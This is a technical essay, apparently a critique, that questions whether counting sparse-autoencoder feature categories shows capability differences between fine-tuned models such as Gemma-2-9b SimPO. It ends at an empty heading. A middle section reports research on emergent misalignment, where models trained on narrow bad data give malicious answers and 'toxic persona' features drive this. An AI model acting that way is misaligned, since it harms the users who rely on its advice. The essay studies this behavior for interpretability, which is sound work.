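Boughorbel and colleagues first trained a crosscoder directly on the two models. On the scale from 0 (chat model only) to 1 (SimPO version only), no feature scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, so none was specific to either model. Most scored between 0.3 and 0.6. They suggest that SimPO adjusts how an already tuned model behaves without adding new internal representations.

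They then compared each model with Gemma-2-9b-pt, the base model from which both descend, using a separate crosscoder for each pair. Each crosscoder covered layer 20 and had a dictionary of 114,688 features. They found 113 features that the chat model had and the base model lacked, and 92 such features for the SimPO version. All the published percentages come from these two lists, which each contain about 0.1% of the features in their dictionary.

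With this design, they answered a different question from the one they started with. A feature on the SimPO list is absent from the base model, but the chat model may well have it too, since the SimPO version started out as the chat model. The lists also come from different dictionaries. Retraining a dictionary on the same model changes many of its features, so the two lists would probably differ somewhat even if SimPO had changed nothing. The abstract attributes the differences to concepts that SimPO "acquired", although the direct comparison found none that only the SimPO version had.

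The direct comparison could also have missed something. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that standard crosscoders overlook the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because the few features allowed to be active at once go to common concepts that both models share. They tested ten models deliberately trained to have quirks, such as a false belief about baking. The standard design found a feature responsible for the quirk in at most five of them. Their own design also sets aside some features to predict the difference between the two models' activations, and it succeeded with all ten. SimPO training is broader than these examples, so it's unclear whether the new design would have found features specific to the SimPO version.

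Scores between 0.3 and 0.6 may also reflect real differences. At 0.3, the feature's direction is 40% shorter in the SimPO version than in the chat model. Kassem and colleagues used a similar scale to compare two identical copies of a Llama model, and the features they had set aside for differences all scored between 0.492 and 0.506. Their result is only a rough reference point because the models and crosscoder designs differ, and a general change in the size of a model's activations can shift every feature's score. Still, the direct comparison may have shown that SimPO made some existing features weaker or stronger.

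### Shared features that look specific to one model

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and present a shared feature as specific to one model. Minder and colleagues traced this to the sparsity penalty in the original design. For a feature with activation f, the penalty is

$$f\left(\lVert d^{base}\rVert + \lVert d^{chat}\rVert\right)$$

where the two lengths are those of the feature's directions in the base and chat models. This penalty causes two kinds of error.

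In **Complete Shrinkage**, the penalty reduces one direction to zero because the concept is weak in that model. Suppose a feature's activation is fixed at 1 and its concept has strength c in a model. Training sets the direction's length s to minimize the squared error plus a penalty, (c − s)² + λs. The minimum is at s = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets directions of length 0.8 and 0, respectively. The concept then appears in the crosscoder as one that only the chat model has.

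In **Latent Decoupling**, the crosscoder represents a shared concept twice, once for each model. A shared feature with activation 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always fire together have the same total penalty, so training does not favor the shared feature.

BatchTopK, the design Minder and colleagues recommend, limits the number of active features instead. It has no length penalty that could shrink a direction to zero, and a concept represented twice counts as two features toward the limit.

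To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model. It finds the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that best reconstructs the base model's activations h over many tokens:

$$\beta^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f(x_i)\,d^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

The same calculation for the chat model gives β^chat, and the ratio ν = β^base/β^chat is near 0 for a feature that is really specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. For example, suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and it fires on two tokens with strengths 2 and 1. If the base model's activations along that direction are 1 and 0.5, then

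$$\beta^{base} = \frac{2\times1 + 1\times0.5}{2^2+1^2} = 0.5$$

If the chat model's activations are 2 and 1, β^chat is 1 and ν is 0.5, so the concept is present in the base model at half strength.

Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio twice to separate the two errors. After Complete Shrinkage, traces of the concept remain in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. After Latent Decoupling, they appear in the part that it reconstructed using other features. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the unreconstructed part and below 0.5 for the reconstructed part.

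A crosscoder trained with the original penalty for Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model, but most of them failed this test. Most of the chat-only features from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The earlier *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reported three clear groups of features: shared, base-specific and chat-specific. Minder and colleagues found that the penalty largely caused this clean separation.

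Boughorbel and colleagues used both BatchTopK and Latent Scaling, so they guarded well against this kind of error, but two limitations remain. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different situations. A crosscoder also misses much of what separates two models. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that a crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference in activations between Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models accounted for about 60% of the gap in their behavior, and the part it left out also accounted for about 60%. (The two parts overlap in their effects, so the figures don't add up to 100%.) An autoencoder trained only on the difference in activations accounted for 88%. The lists of 113 and 92 features are therefore probably incomplete, and a category's share of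 a list may not be its share of everything that changed.

### The counts behind the percentages

Claude 3 Opus did all the labeling. For each feature, it read the documents that activated the feature most and wrote a name of one to five words, a longer description, and its confidence in the interpretation. Given a second prompt, it grouped the descriptions into 30 categories, which form seven classes. Boughorbel and colleagues had first tried categories from linguistics, such as syntax, but found them too narrow. They report no explanation scores and no second labeler, and they don't separate confident labels from doubtful ones in their results.

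The paper describes the taxonomy as obtained for the SimPO features. If Claude derived it from that list alone, it may fit the chat model's features less well.

Each published figure is a category's share of the features on a list. The chat model's percentages fit a total of 112 features and no other total up to 113. The SimPO version's percentages fit a total of 89 and no other up to 92. Multiplying the shares by these totals gives the counts below, which are reconstructed but reproduce each published percentage to two decimal places.

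| Class | Chat model | SimPO version | Published change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure control | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| User interaction management | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| Specialized capabilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
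| No class | 1 | 0 | |
| Total | 112 | 89 | |

The totals are slightly smaller than the 113 and 92 features the paper reports, and the paper doesn't explain the missing four.

The abstract mixes figures from two levels of the taxonomy. Those for safety and "multilingual capabilities" cover whole classes, while those for instruction following, model self-reference and hallucination (made-up statements) cover single categories.

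### Why the shares trade off

If a category has a features on the chat model's list and b on the SimPO list, the published change is

$$\frac{b/89}{a/112} - 1 \approx 1.258\,\frac{b}{a} - 1$$

Because the SimPO list is shorter, a category with the same number of features on both lists shows an increase of 25.8%. Most of the 32.8% increase in safety comes from this effect, and the rest comes from one additional feature. Information processing and format control both have fewer features on the SimPO list, yet the paper reports increases for both.

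Shares of a whole must add up to 100%, so one can't rise unless another falls. Suppose fine-tuning had removed 23 features unrelated to safety and left the 18 safety features unchanged. Safety's share would have risen from 16.1% (18 of 112) to 20.2% (18 of 89), and someone who saw only the shares might conclude that fine-tuning had strengthened safety. Similarly, adding safety features would make coding appear to decline even if every coding feature remained.

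Using shares is still reasonable, because comparing raw counts could also mislead. The length of each list depends on how the crosscoder's training went and where the researchers set the cutoffs. Shares describe the makeup of a list well, but the paper uses them to support claims about amounts, namely that SimPO enhanced some capabilities and diminished others.

### Could the differences be chance?

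Fisher's exact test gives a rough answer. Put all 201 features in one pile, six of which concern instruction following, and deal 89 of them at random to the SimPO list. The probability that exactly k of the six end up there is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{89}{k}\binom{112}{6-k}}{\binom{201}{6}}$$

The probability of the observed result, k = 4, is 0.18. Adding to this the probabilities of the other results that are no more likely (0, 1, 5 and 6) gives a p-value of 0.41. So if the lists differed only by chance, a split at least this unusual would occur about 41% of the time. The other changes in the abstract are no more convincing.

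| Change in the abstract | Chat model | SimPO version | Published change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% | 0.41 |
| Multilingual (the linguistic class) | 7 | 8 | +43.8% | 0.59 |
| Safety | 18 | 19 | +32.8% | 0.36 |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% | 0.39 |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% | 0.39 |

The paper gives figures for seven classes and ten categories. All 17 p-values are above 0.35, even though the ten categories are among those that changed most. A chi-square test of all seven classes together gives a p-value of 0.90, so the two lists are about as similar as two random samples from the same population would be.

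For safety, the share rose by 5.3 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of

$$0.053 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.161\times0.839}{112}+\frac{0.213\times0.787}{89}} = 0.053 \pm 0.109$$

or from about −6 to +16 points. As a relative change, the interval runs from a 26% decrease to a 138% increase. For the difference to reach the usual 5% significance level, 26 of the 89 SimPO features would have had to concern safety, instead of 19.

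These tests don't show that the two models are the same, since the interval for safety includes a large increase. They also treat features as independent draws, which is only approximately true. If one concept had split into several features, for example, the real uncertainty would be greater. The tests are needed because a claim about the models should also hold for another dictionary trained on the same models. A claim about only these two dictionaries would need no test, since their feature lists are complete rather than samples.

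Boughorbel and colleagues also compare the chat model with a version trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an older method. They conclude that DPO improved the model's style but somewhat reduced its safety and language ability. The published shares are consistent with a list of 109 features for the DPO version. Safety falls from 18 features to 16 and the linguistic class from seven to six, and no class changes by more than four features.

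### Changing one label

Each category has so few features that a single labeling decision can change a result substantially. If Claude had put one of the four SimPO features for instruction following in another category, the increase would have been 88.8% instead of 151.7%. The table shows how one such change would affect each of four headline results.

| Category or class | Published change | SimPO features after one label changes | New change |
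|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +151.7% | 3 instead of 4 | +88.8% |
| Hallucination detection | −68.5% | 2 instead of 1 | −37.1% |
| Linguistic capabilities | +43.8% | 7 instead of 8 | +25.8% |
| Safety | +32.8% | 18 instead of 19 | +25.8% |

In the last two rows, the new figure is the one that equal counts produce. Assuming one changed label is modest, because the experts in the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Mai and colleagues often disagreed about categories.

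The features missing from the counts could matter more. If all three missing SimPO features concerned hallucination and the chat model's missing one didn't, both lists would have four such features, and the 68.5% decrease would become a 22.8% increase. This extreme case is unlikely, but it is consistent with the published figures.

### Changing the taxonomy

Other results depend on where the taxonomy draws its boundaries. In each row below, the labels stay the same and only the grouping changes.

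| Change to the grouping | Published change | New change |
|---|---|---|
| Report the class that contains instruction following | +151.7% | −13.5% |
| Merge hallucination detection with factual verification | −68.5% | −16.1% |
| Move model self-reference into safety | +32.8% | +7.2% |

Instruction following belongs to the user interaction class, which fell from 16 features to 11, mainly because "query classification" fell from ten to five. The abstract could have reported a decline in handling users' requests if it had used class-level counts here, as it did for safety.

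Hallucination detection and factual verification belong to different classes but have similar definitions. The taxonomy defines hallucination detection as recognizing false statements in the model's output, and factual verification as checking whether claims agree with the information provided. A feature that fires on a summary containing an error could fit either category. Together, the two categories have six features on the chat model's list and four on the SimPO list.

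Model self-reference includes disclosing that the model is an AI and has limitations, which many people would count as part of safety. The taxonomy puts it under specialized capabilities, along with coding and creative writing. Moving it to safety would give that category 27 features for the chat model and 23 for the SimPO version, and would shrink the decline in specialized capabilities from 17.4% to 7.0%.

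Regrouping can also strengthen a result. The paper's discussion treats instruction following and template following as one capability, and each went from two features to four. Merged, they go from four features to eight, with the same increase of 151.7% and a p-value of 0.14. This is the best evidence in the paper for any of its headline changes, but the p-value is somewhat too low because the reason to merge the two categories became apparent only after both had risen.

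None of these groupings is clearly more correct than the published one.

### Comparison with the leaderboard

Boughorbel and colleagues compare their results with LMArena scores, which use the Elo system from chess. A lead of D points corresponds to an expected share of votes of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

so a lead of 15 points means winning about 52% of the time. The table shows how far the SimPO version was ahead of the chat model in September 2025.

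| LMArena category | Lead | Lead after adjusting for style |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 20 | 15 |
| Instruction following | 12 | 8 |
| Coding | 19 | 6 |
| Math | 10 | −12 |
| Creative writing | 33 | 26 |
| German | 34 | 27 |
| Chinese | 40 | 27 |

The SimPO version gained less in instruction following than overall, with or without the adjustment. Its lead of 8 points corresponds to winning about 51% of the time, so voters barely preferred it, despite the large improvement that the feature counts seemed to show. This lead may be partly noise. The report on the original models, *Gemma 2* (2024), gave the chat model's overall score at the time a margin of +3 to −5 points, and scores for single categories are based on fewer votes.

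The paper says the SimPO version's scores reflect a 17.4% decline in "technical capabilities" such as code and math. That figure is for the whole class of specialized capabilities, which has no category for math. Five of the 11 features lost from this class concern self-reference, and three concern code. The class also includes creative writing, where the SimPO version has one of its larger leads. It leads slightly in coding and trails only in math.

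Even the loss in math depends on when the researchers looked at the leaderboard. In another version of the paper, Boughorbel and colleagues list style-adjusted leads of 11 points for both math and coding, the smallest gains in that table, and draw the same conclusion. The model card shows no technical decline either. The score on GSM, a test of school mathematics, rose from 87.4 to 88.0. The large gains were on tests of which answers a judge prefers, such as AlpacaEval 2, where the length-adjusted win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. SimPO may therefore have improved how well the model responds to instructions, but the feature counts add little evidence of that improvement.

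Boughorbel and colleagues attribute the higher scores in English, German and Chinese to the increase in the linguistic class, which grew by one feature. They also mention that the SimPO version did worse in Japanese and Korean, and that the features didn't capture this, possibly because the crosscoder's training data contained little text in those languages. No leaderboard category covers safety, and the paper includes no other behavioral test of it.

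### Features as leads

In their abstract, Boughorbel and colleagues describe their method as attributing performance gaps to "concrete mechanistic capabilities". They are more cautious when discussing the paper's limits, where they say that the patterns may not hold for other models or training methods, and that their analysis can't show that the differences in features caused the differences in performance.

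The best argument for the method is that it can suggest differences nobody thought to test for. Without looking for any particular topic, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, one in Meta's Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers then amplified or suppressed these features and saw the expected changes in the models' answers. Each finding relies on one feature and a test of what it does, so it doesn't require counting features. The study's new crosscoder design produced more false positives in an artificial test. These are acceptable when someone will examine each feature, but they would distort a count.

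The SimPO comparison also suggests features to investigate, and Boughorbel and colleagues have released their crosscoders and data. The category for filtering sexual content has five features on the chat model's list and seven on the SimPO list. That difference is too small to show a change, but researchers could read the 12 features and check whether the two models respond differently to the kinds of request that activate them. The direct crosscoder may be a better place to look, because it represents both models with the same features. Features near 0.3 are noticeably weaker in the SimPO version, and researchers can find them without matching two separate lists.

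## Whether a category of features is evidence of a capability

A label such as "dangerous requests" can stand for three different claims, each of which needs its own test. The first is that the feature fires on dangerous requests. The second is that the feature makes the model refuse them. The third is that the model is good at refusing the requests it should refuse.

| Claim about | How to test it | What would refute it |
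|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Record where the feature fires on dangerous and harmless requests | It is silent on many dangerous ones or fires on many harmless ones |
| Effects | Amplify the feature or switch it off | The model refuses as often as before |
| Ability | Grade the model's answers to new requests | It complies with dangerous ones or refuses harmless ones |

Suppose a feature of the imaginary model B fires on 95 of 100 dangerous requests and on 2 of 100 harmless ones. The explanation "requests for dangerous help" has a balanced accuracy of 96.5%, so researchers file the feature under "Safety". But model B refuses only 60 of the 100 dangerous requests, and it refuses the same 60 when the researchers switch the feature off. The explanation is right about what triggers the feature, but it would be wrong to conclude that the feature causes these refusals or that model B reliably refuses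 dangerous requests.

Real models show a similar gap. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that two chat models represent harm and refusal with separate sets of features. In one of them, a Llama model, the features specific to a kind of harm had little effect on refusal by themselves.

Liu and colleagues found that a feature's triggers and effects often differ in meaning. Yet most category counts, including the one in the SimPO comparison, use labels that describe only the triggers.

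### Whether a feature fires on everything its label covers

Even the claim about what triggers a feature is stronger than it looks, because readers will assume that a feature labeled "harmful requests" fires on all harmful requests. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an early test of this assumption, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues had explained with GPT-4. They drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of them. They then searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and only 50% of those fit the explanation. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

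The original scores didn't help identify the better explanations. Their correlation with the new results was −0.1, but all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

When a sparse autoencoder feature misses a case like "Thursday", the explanation could be wrong, or the feature may fire on only some examples of its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by testing features without using explanations. They gave 15 passages that activate a feature to GPT-4.1 mini and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

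They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of explanations, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 could have scored low by chance. If every feature fired on 80% of similar text, about 44 of the 1,347 would still score 0.5 or less, but almost none would score 0.2 or less, so the 23 do often fail to fire on similar text.

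Another possible cause is that GPT-4.1 mini wrote passages that weren't similar enough to the features' activating examples. To check this, people rated 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature, along with passages that had activated it, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the passages that failed to be indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of those that succeeded.

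So most features with good explanations are fairly sensitive, at least among those that Tian and colleagues could test. They excluded 79% of this dictionary's features, which either fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened. They also found that features in larger dictionaries are less sensitive on average. A larger dictionary may therefore have more features under "Safety" while each one covers less of what its label describes.

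High sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a label fits, because the new passages imitate the examples. If all 15 examples are requests for drugs, a feature that fires on every drug request has a sensitivity of 1. It could still be labeled "harmful requests" even if it never fires on requests about weapons. To test the label, researchers need texts that cover the whole category, including kinds missing from the feature's examples.

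### Whether labels predict effects

Huang and colleagues also tested effects, using prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on the same prompt with the year 2000, recorded the activations of certain neurons, and copied them into the run with 2023. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. For a neuron a, a prompt b, a source prompt s and the activation z recorded on s, the test is

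$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where M is the model's run and τ reads off its answer. The score is the share of prompt pairs that pass.

This effectively tested categories, because the researchers copied the activations of many neurons with similar explanations at once. The categories were numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered 27% of the explanations. For each category, the researchers compared the neurons whose explanations scored best against two groups of the same size, one of random neurons and one of neurons whose activations closely tracked the category's words in the test prompts.

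On most tasks, changing the neurons chosen by explanation altered the model's answer about as often as changing random ones. The explanations did better for numbers, but the neurons they picked out still did far worse than those chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the words accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The model was therefore using the information, but the explanations poorly identified which neurons carried it. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to alter the answer.

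Sparse autoencoder features are easier to explain than neurons, so the 2023 figures probably don't apply to them. Later evidence is more mixed. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined features through the model's weights, without text or an explainer. They multiplied the encoder weights by the model's token embeddings to find the input tokens each feature responds to. They also multiplied the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, as in the output-based explanations described earlier, to find the tokens each feature promotes.

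Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a clear output meaning if its ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualified. That share depends on the cutoffs, which they set at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The pattern across layers depends less on the cutoffs. In Gemma, the share is high in the first and last layers and lower in between. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly recognize input tokens. Almost none of them have a clear output meaning, but over half of the features in the last layer do.

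To test whether the weights predict real effects, they switched off 100 qualifying features per layer, one at a time, each on the prompt that activated it most strongly. They measured the change in the score (logit) of the feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer and model, the change was larger than for a comparable feature without a clear output meaning. Median changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the qualifying features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

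The other three quarters may still be useful, because some features change which earlier words the next layer attends to, and a list of promoted tokens can't show that. But a category built from features in Gemma's middle layers, as in the SimPO comparison, probably contains many features whose effect on the output can't be read from their direction.

### Labels from tagged text

Better labels may predict effects better. Instead of asking a language model for explanations, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They treated each feature of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary as a detector: if it fires on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, it predicts the tag. They then matched features to tags with a modified F1 score:

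$$F1^c = \frac{2TP}{2TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and π is the share of posts with the tag. The constant π₀, set at 0.001, makes the score behave as if every tag occurred on one post in a thousand. For a tag on 1% of posts, c is about 10, so each false alarm counts as ten. This heavily penalizes overly broad labels, which tend to pass under ordinary detection scores.

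AxBench tests how well researchers can make a model include a given concept in its answers. On this benchmark, these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better. An earlier study using the same benchmark had concluded that sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple baselines.

The labels only partly explain the steering results. Jørgensen and Hansen also discarded features with a low output score, which estimates how well a feature will steer the model, and chose the best steering strength for each feature separately. They report that the features were "surprisingly causal" of their labels even without the output filter, which is the more relevant result for labeling. That result still concerns a feature's effect on the output, and steering a model to mention baseball in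 every answer doesn't teach it anything about baseball.

### Features chosen for their effects

Another approach is to find the features that cause a behavior and label them afterward. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

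They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after such training and calculated how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million features had changed. They amplified the 1,000 features with the largest increases one at a time in the original model, and kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. Suppressing these features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers read the text that activated the features and wrote labels only after these tests.

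The strongest feature, labeled "toxic persona", activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Its change in activation separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the behavioral test detected any misalignment.

Sorting by label could have missed the mechanism. The other nine labels include "understatement", "scathing review", "conflict in fiction" and "first person narrative". A labeler working from a taxonomy would probably put most of these under creative writing or style, so a count of "Safety" features would leave them out.

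The features also had different effects. Amplifying "toxic persona" increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while amplifying "sarcasm/satire" could produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues describe the case as relatively easy because they already knew which behavior to look for, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief.

A follow-up study got worse results when it chose features by their labels before testing them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also started from the features that had changed most, but then read the explanations and picked around 30 features per model that sounded relevant, such as those for manipulation or mockery. Of these, 20% caused misalignment when amplified.

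That is far better than chance, since features drawn at random from the same pool almost never had the effect in the three models where this comparison was made. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers at each feature's best strength.

| Model | Chosen by explanation | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

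The averages are low because most of the chosen features had little effect, though a few had a large one. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the fine-tuned models. The size of a feature's change in activation didn't predict its effect.

One success in five tries is excellent for someone looking for a mechanism, but it is a serious problem for someone counting features. Suppose the imaginary models A and B have 12 and 18 features with a relevant label, and each feature has a 20% chance of actually causing the behavior. About 38% of the time, model B would have the same number of causal features as model A or fewer.

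Vetter and colleagues also found that the features that best induced misalignment when amplified weren't always the ones that best removed it when suppressed. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the strongest feature did not consistently realign the fine-tuned models. Amplifying a feature shows that it can produce a behavior, but researchers have to suppress the feature to learn whether the model was relying on it.

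### Reasoning features

Ability labels are especially doubtful when the ability has a characteristic vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give detailed results for the word-insertion test mentioned earlier. They followed the usual method for finding reasoning features, comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary web text and taking the 100 features that differed most. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words that activate it most into ordinary text.

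The main results cover 1,400 features across 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, though some features may be counted more than once. The inserted words had a large effect on 44% of them and at least a small effect on 74%. These shares are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several ways of inserting words and kept the largest effect.

For features that didn't respond to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples in up to ten rounds. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature to at least half its usual maximum, and it paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature nearly stopped firing. None of the 248 features tested this way counted as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

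Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty favors such phrases. Suppose a passage of reasoning contains a cue word with strength 1 along its own direction, while the rest of the reasoning has strength 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. Under a penalty of λ = 0.4 per unit of activation, the best code subtracts λ/2 = 0.2 from every strength and sets anything below that to zero. The cue's strength falls to 0.8 and the rest of the reasoning disappears, although the two parts began with equal total energy (1² = 100 × 0.1²). This is an idealized argument about a fixed dictionary, and they present it only as a motivation for the tests.

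They also amplified the three top features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, and gave the model two difficult tests, AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Without amplification, the model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA. The table shows how amplifying each feature changed these scores, in percentage points.

| Amplified feature | Change on AIME | Change on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
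| 1053 | −6.7 | −24.3 |
| 0 | −16.7 | −17.7 |
| 578 | none | −4.6 |

Amplification never improved the scores. That doesn't prove the features are irrelevant to reasoning, because strong amplification can damage any model's answers.

A feature also counted as genuine only if it survived a determined search for exceptions, a standard that many useful features for simpler concepts might fail. Ma and colleagues note that a model could spread reasoning over many features, which their tests of individual features would miss. Results from Venhoff and colleagues suggest this, since steering with their reasoning categories improved a base model's accuracy much more than steering with random categories. The evidence therefore counts against labeling a single feature "reasoning" just because it fires on reasoning text, but leaves open whether a group of features can support that label.

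### Using features to find weak areas

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, avoid inferring ability from features at all. They take ability from the model's answers on benchmarks and use features only to sort the questions. If m is the model's score on question i and s is a feature's average activation on that question, the feature's score is

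$$\chi = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Suppose a feature has activations of 4, 1 and 0 on three questions, and the model gets the first wrong and the others right. The feature's score is (0 × 4 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0)/5 = 0.2, even though the model answered two thirds of the questions correctly. A low score suggests that the model does poorly on questions that activate the feature. Bohacek and colleagues state that activation of a concept doesn't imply competence in it.

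For Llama 3.1 8B, features about programming had some of the highest scores over ten benchmarks, and a feature labeled "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" had one of the lowest. The benchmarks test factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, so the low score means that Llama did badly on questions of those kinds when the feature was active. It doesn't show that Llama is bad at refusing requests. Many other scores will also not measure the ability that the label suggests, because a language-model judge rated no more than 34.5% of the Llama dictionary's features as relevant to any one benchmark.

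Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that question difficulty is another complication. A feature for square roots may score low because square roots appear in the hardest questions, even if the model handles them well.

Most of the paper's checks on its scores concern reliability. Randomly dropping 20% of the questions barely changed the scores. Using features from a Gemma model to sort Llama's results gave similar broad themes. Removing questions linked to the best-scoring features lowered the median score, and removing those linked to the worst raised it, but the formula makes both changes likely whatever the features mean.

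One check tested new behavior. A feature for "Foreign languages, names" had a low score in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The researchers wrote a logic problem about two people and gave it to the model ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them.

This is the right kind of test because it uses a label to predict answers that played no part in the scores. The result is weak, though, because Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07 and all 20 runs used the same problem. The comparison also can't separate the effect of foreign names from that of names in general, which would require a version with names such as John and Peter. Testing a few hundred problems, each in three versions, would settle the matter with little effort.

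### From a category to a capability

Researchers need to test a model's behavior before claiming that it is good at something. Counting the features in a category can't replace that test, but the category can help explain the result if switching off its features changes the behavior.

Suppose model A refuses 80% of dangerous requests and model B refuses 90%. Researchers want to know whether B's "Safety" features explain the difference. They switch off all the "Safety" features in both models and, as a control, switch off random features that are equally active. The last two rows show two possible outcomes.

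| Features switched off | Model A refuses | Model B refuses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Random | 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| "Safety", outcome 1 | 79% | 82% | 3 points |
| "Safety", outcome 2 | 72% | 82% | 10 points |

In outcome 1, most of the difference disappears, so the category accounts for much of model B's advantage. In outcome 2, both models depend on the category equally, so it explains none of the difference. Testing only model B wouldn't distinguish the two outcomes, because it drops eight points in both.

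The test needs enough requests to detect the original difference of 10 points. The margin of error is about 10 points with 100 requests per model and about 3 with 1,000. The test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score 100% on the dangerous ones, and it needs unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, to check whether switching off the category damages the model in general.

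If refusals don't change at all, the category may still accurately describe what the features fire on. Refusals could depend on other features, or on the part of the model's activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In either case, the number of "Safety" features wouldn't be evidence of how well the model refuses.

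## Testing a conclusion against other labelers and taxonomies

A category count depends on the labeler, the taxonomy and the dictionary, and researchers can find out how much by changing these and counting again. Suppose they have reported that "Safety" has 12 features in the imaginary model A and 18 in model B, an increase of 50%. This conclusion could survive a recount in three ways:

- **Direction:** model B still has more "Safety" features.
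- **Size:** the increase is still close to 50%, say between 25% and 100%.
- **Ranking:** "Safety" still grows more than the other categories.

A recount can support only part of a conclusion. If it shows "Safety" growing by 50% and "Coding" by 80%, the original finding about the direction and size of the growth in "Safety" still holds, but "Safety" no longer ranks above "Coding", so the result no longer suggests that the training affected safety in particular. Researchers should decide what counts as "similar" before the recount, since it is easy to apply that word to almost any result afterward.

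### Crossed re-analysis

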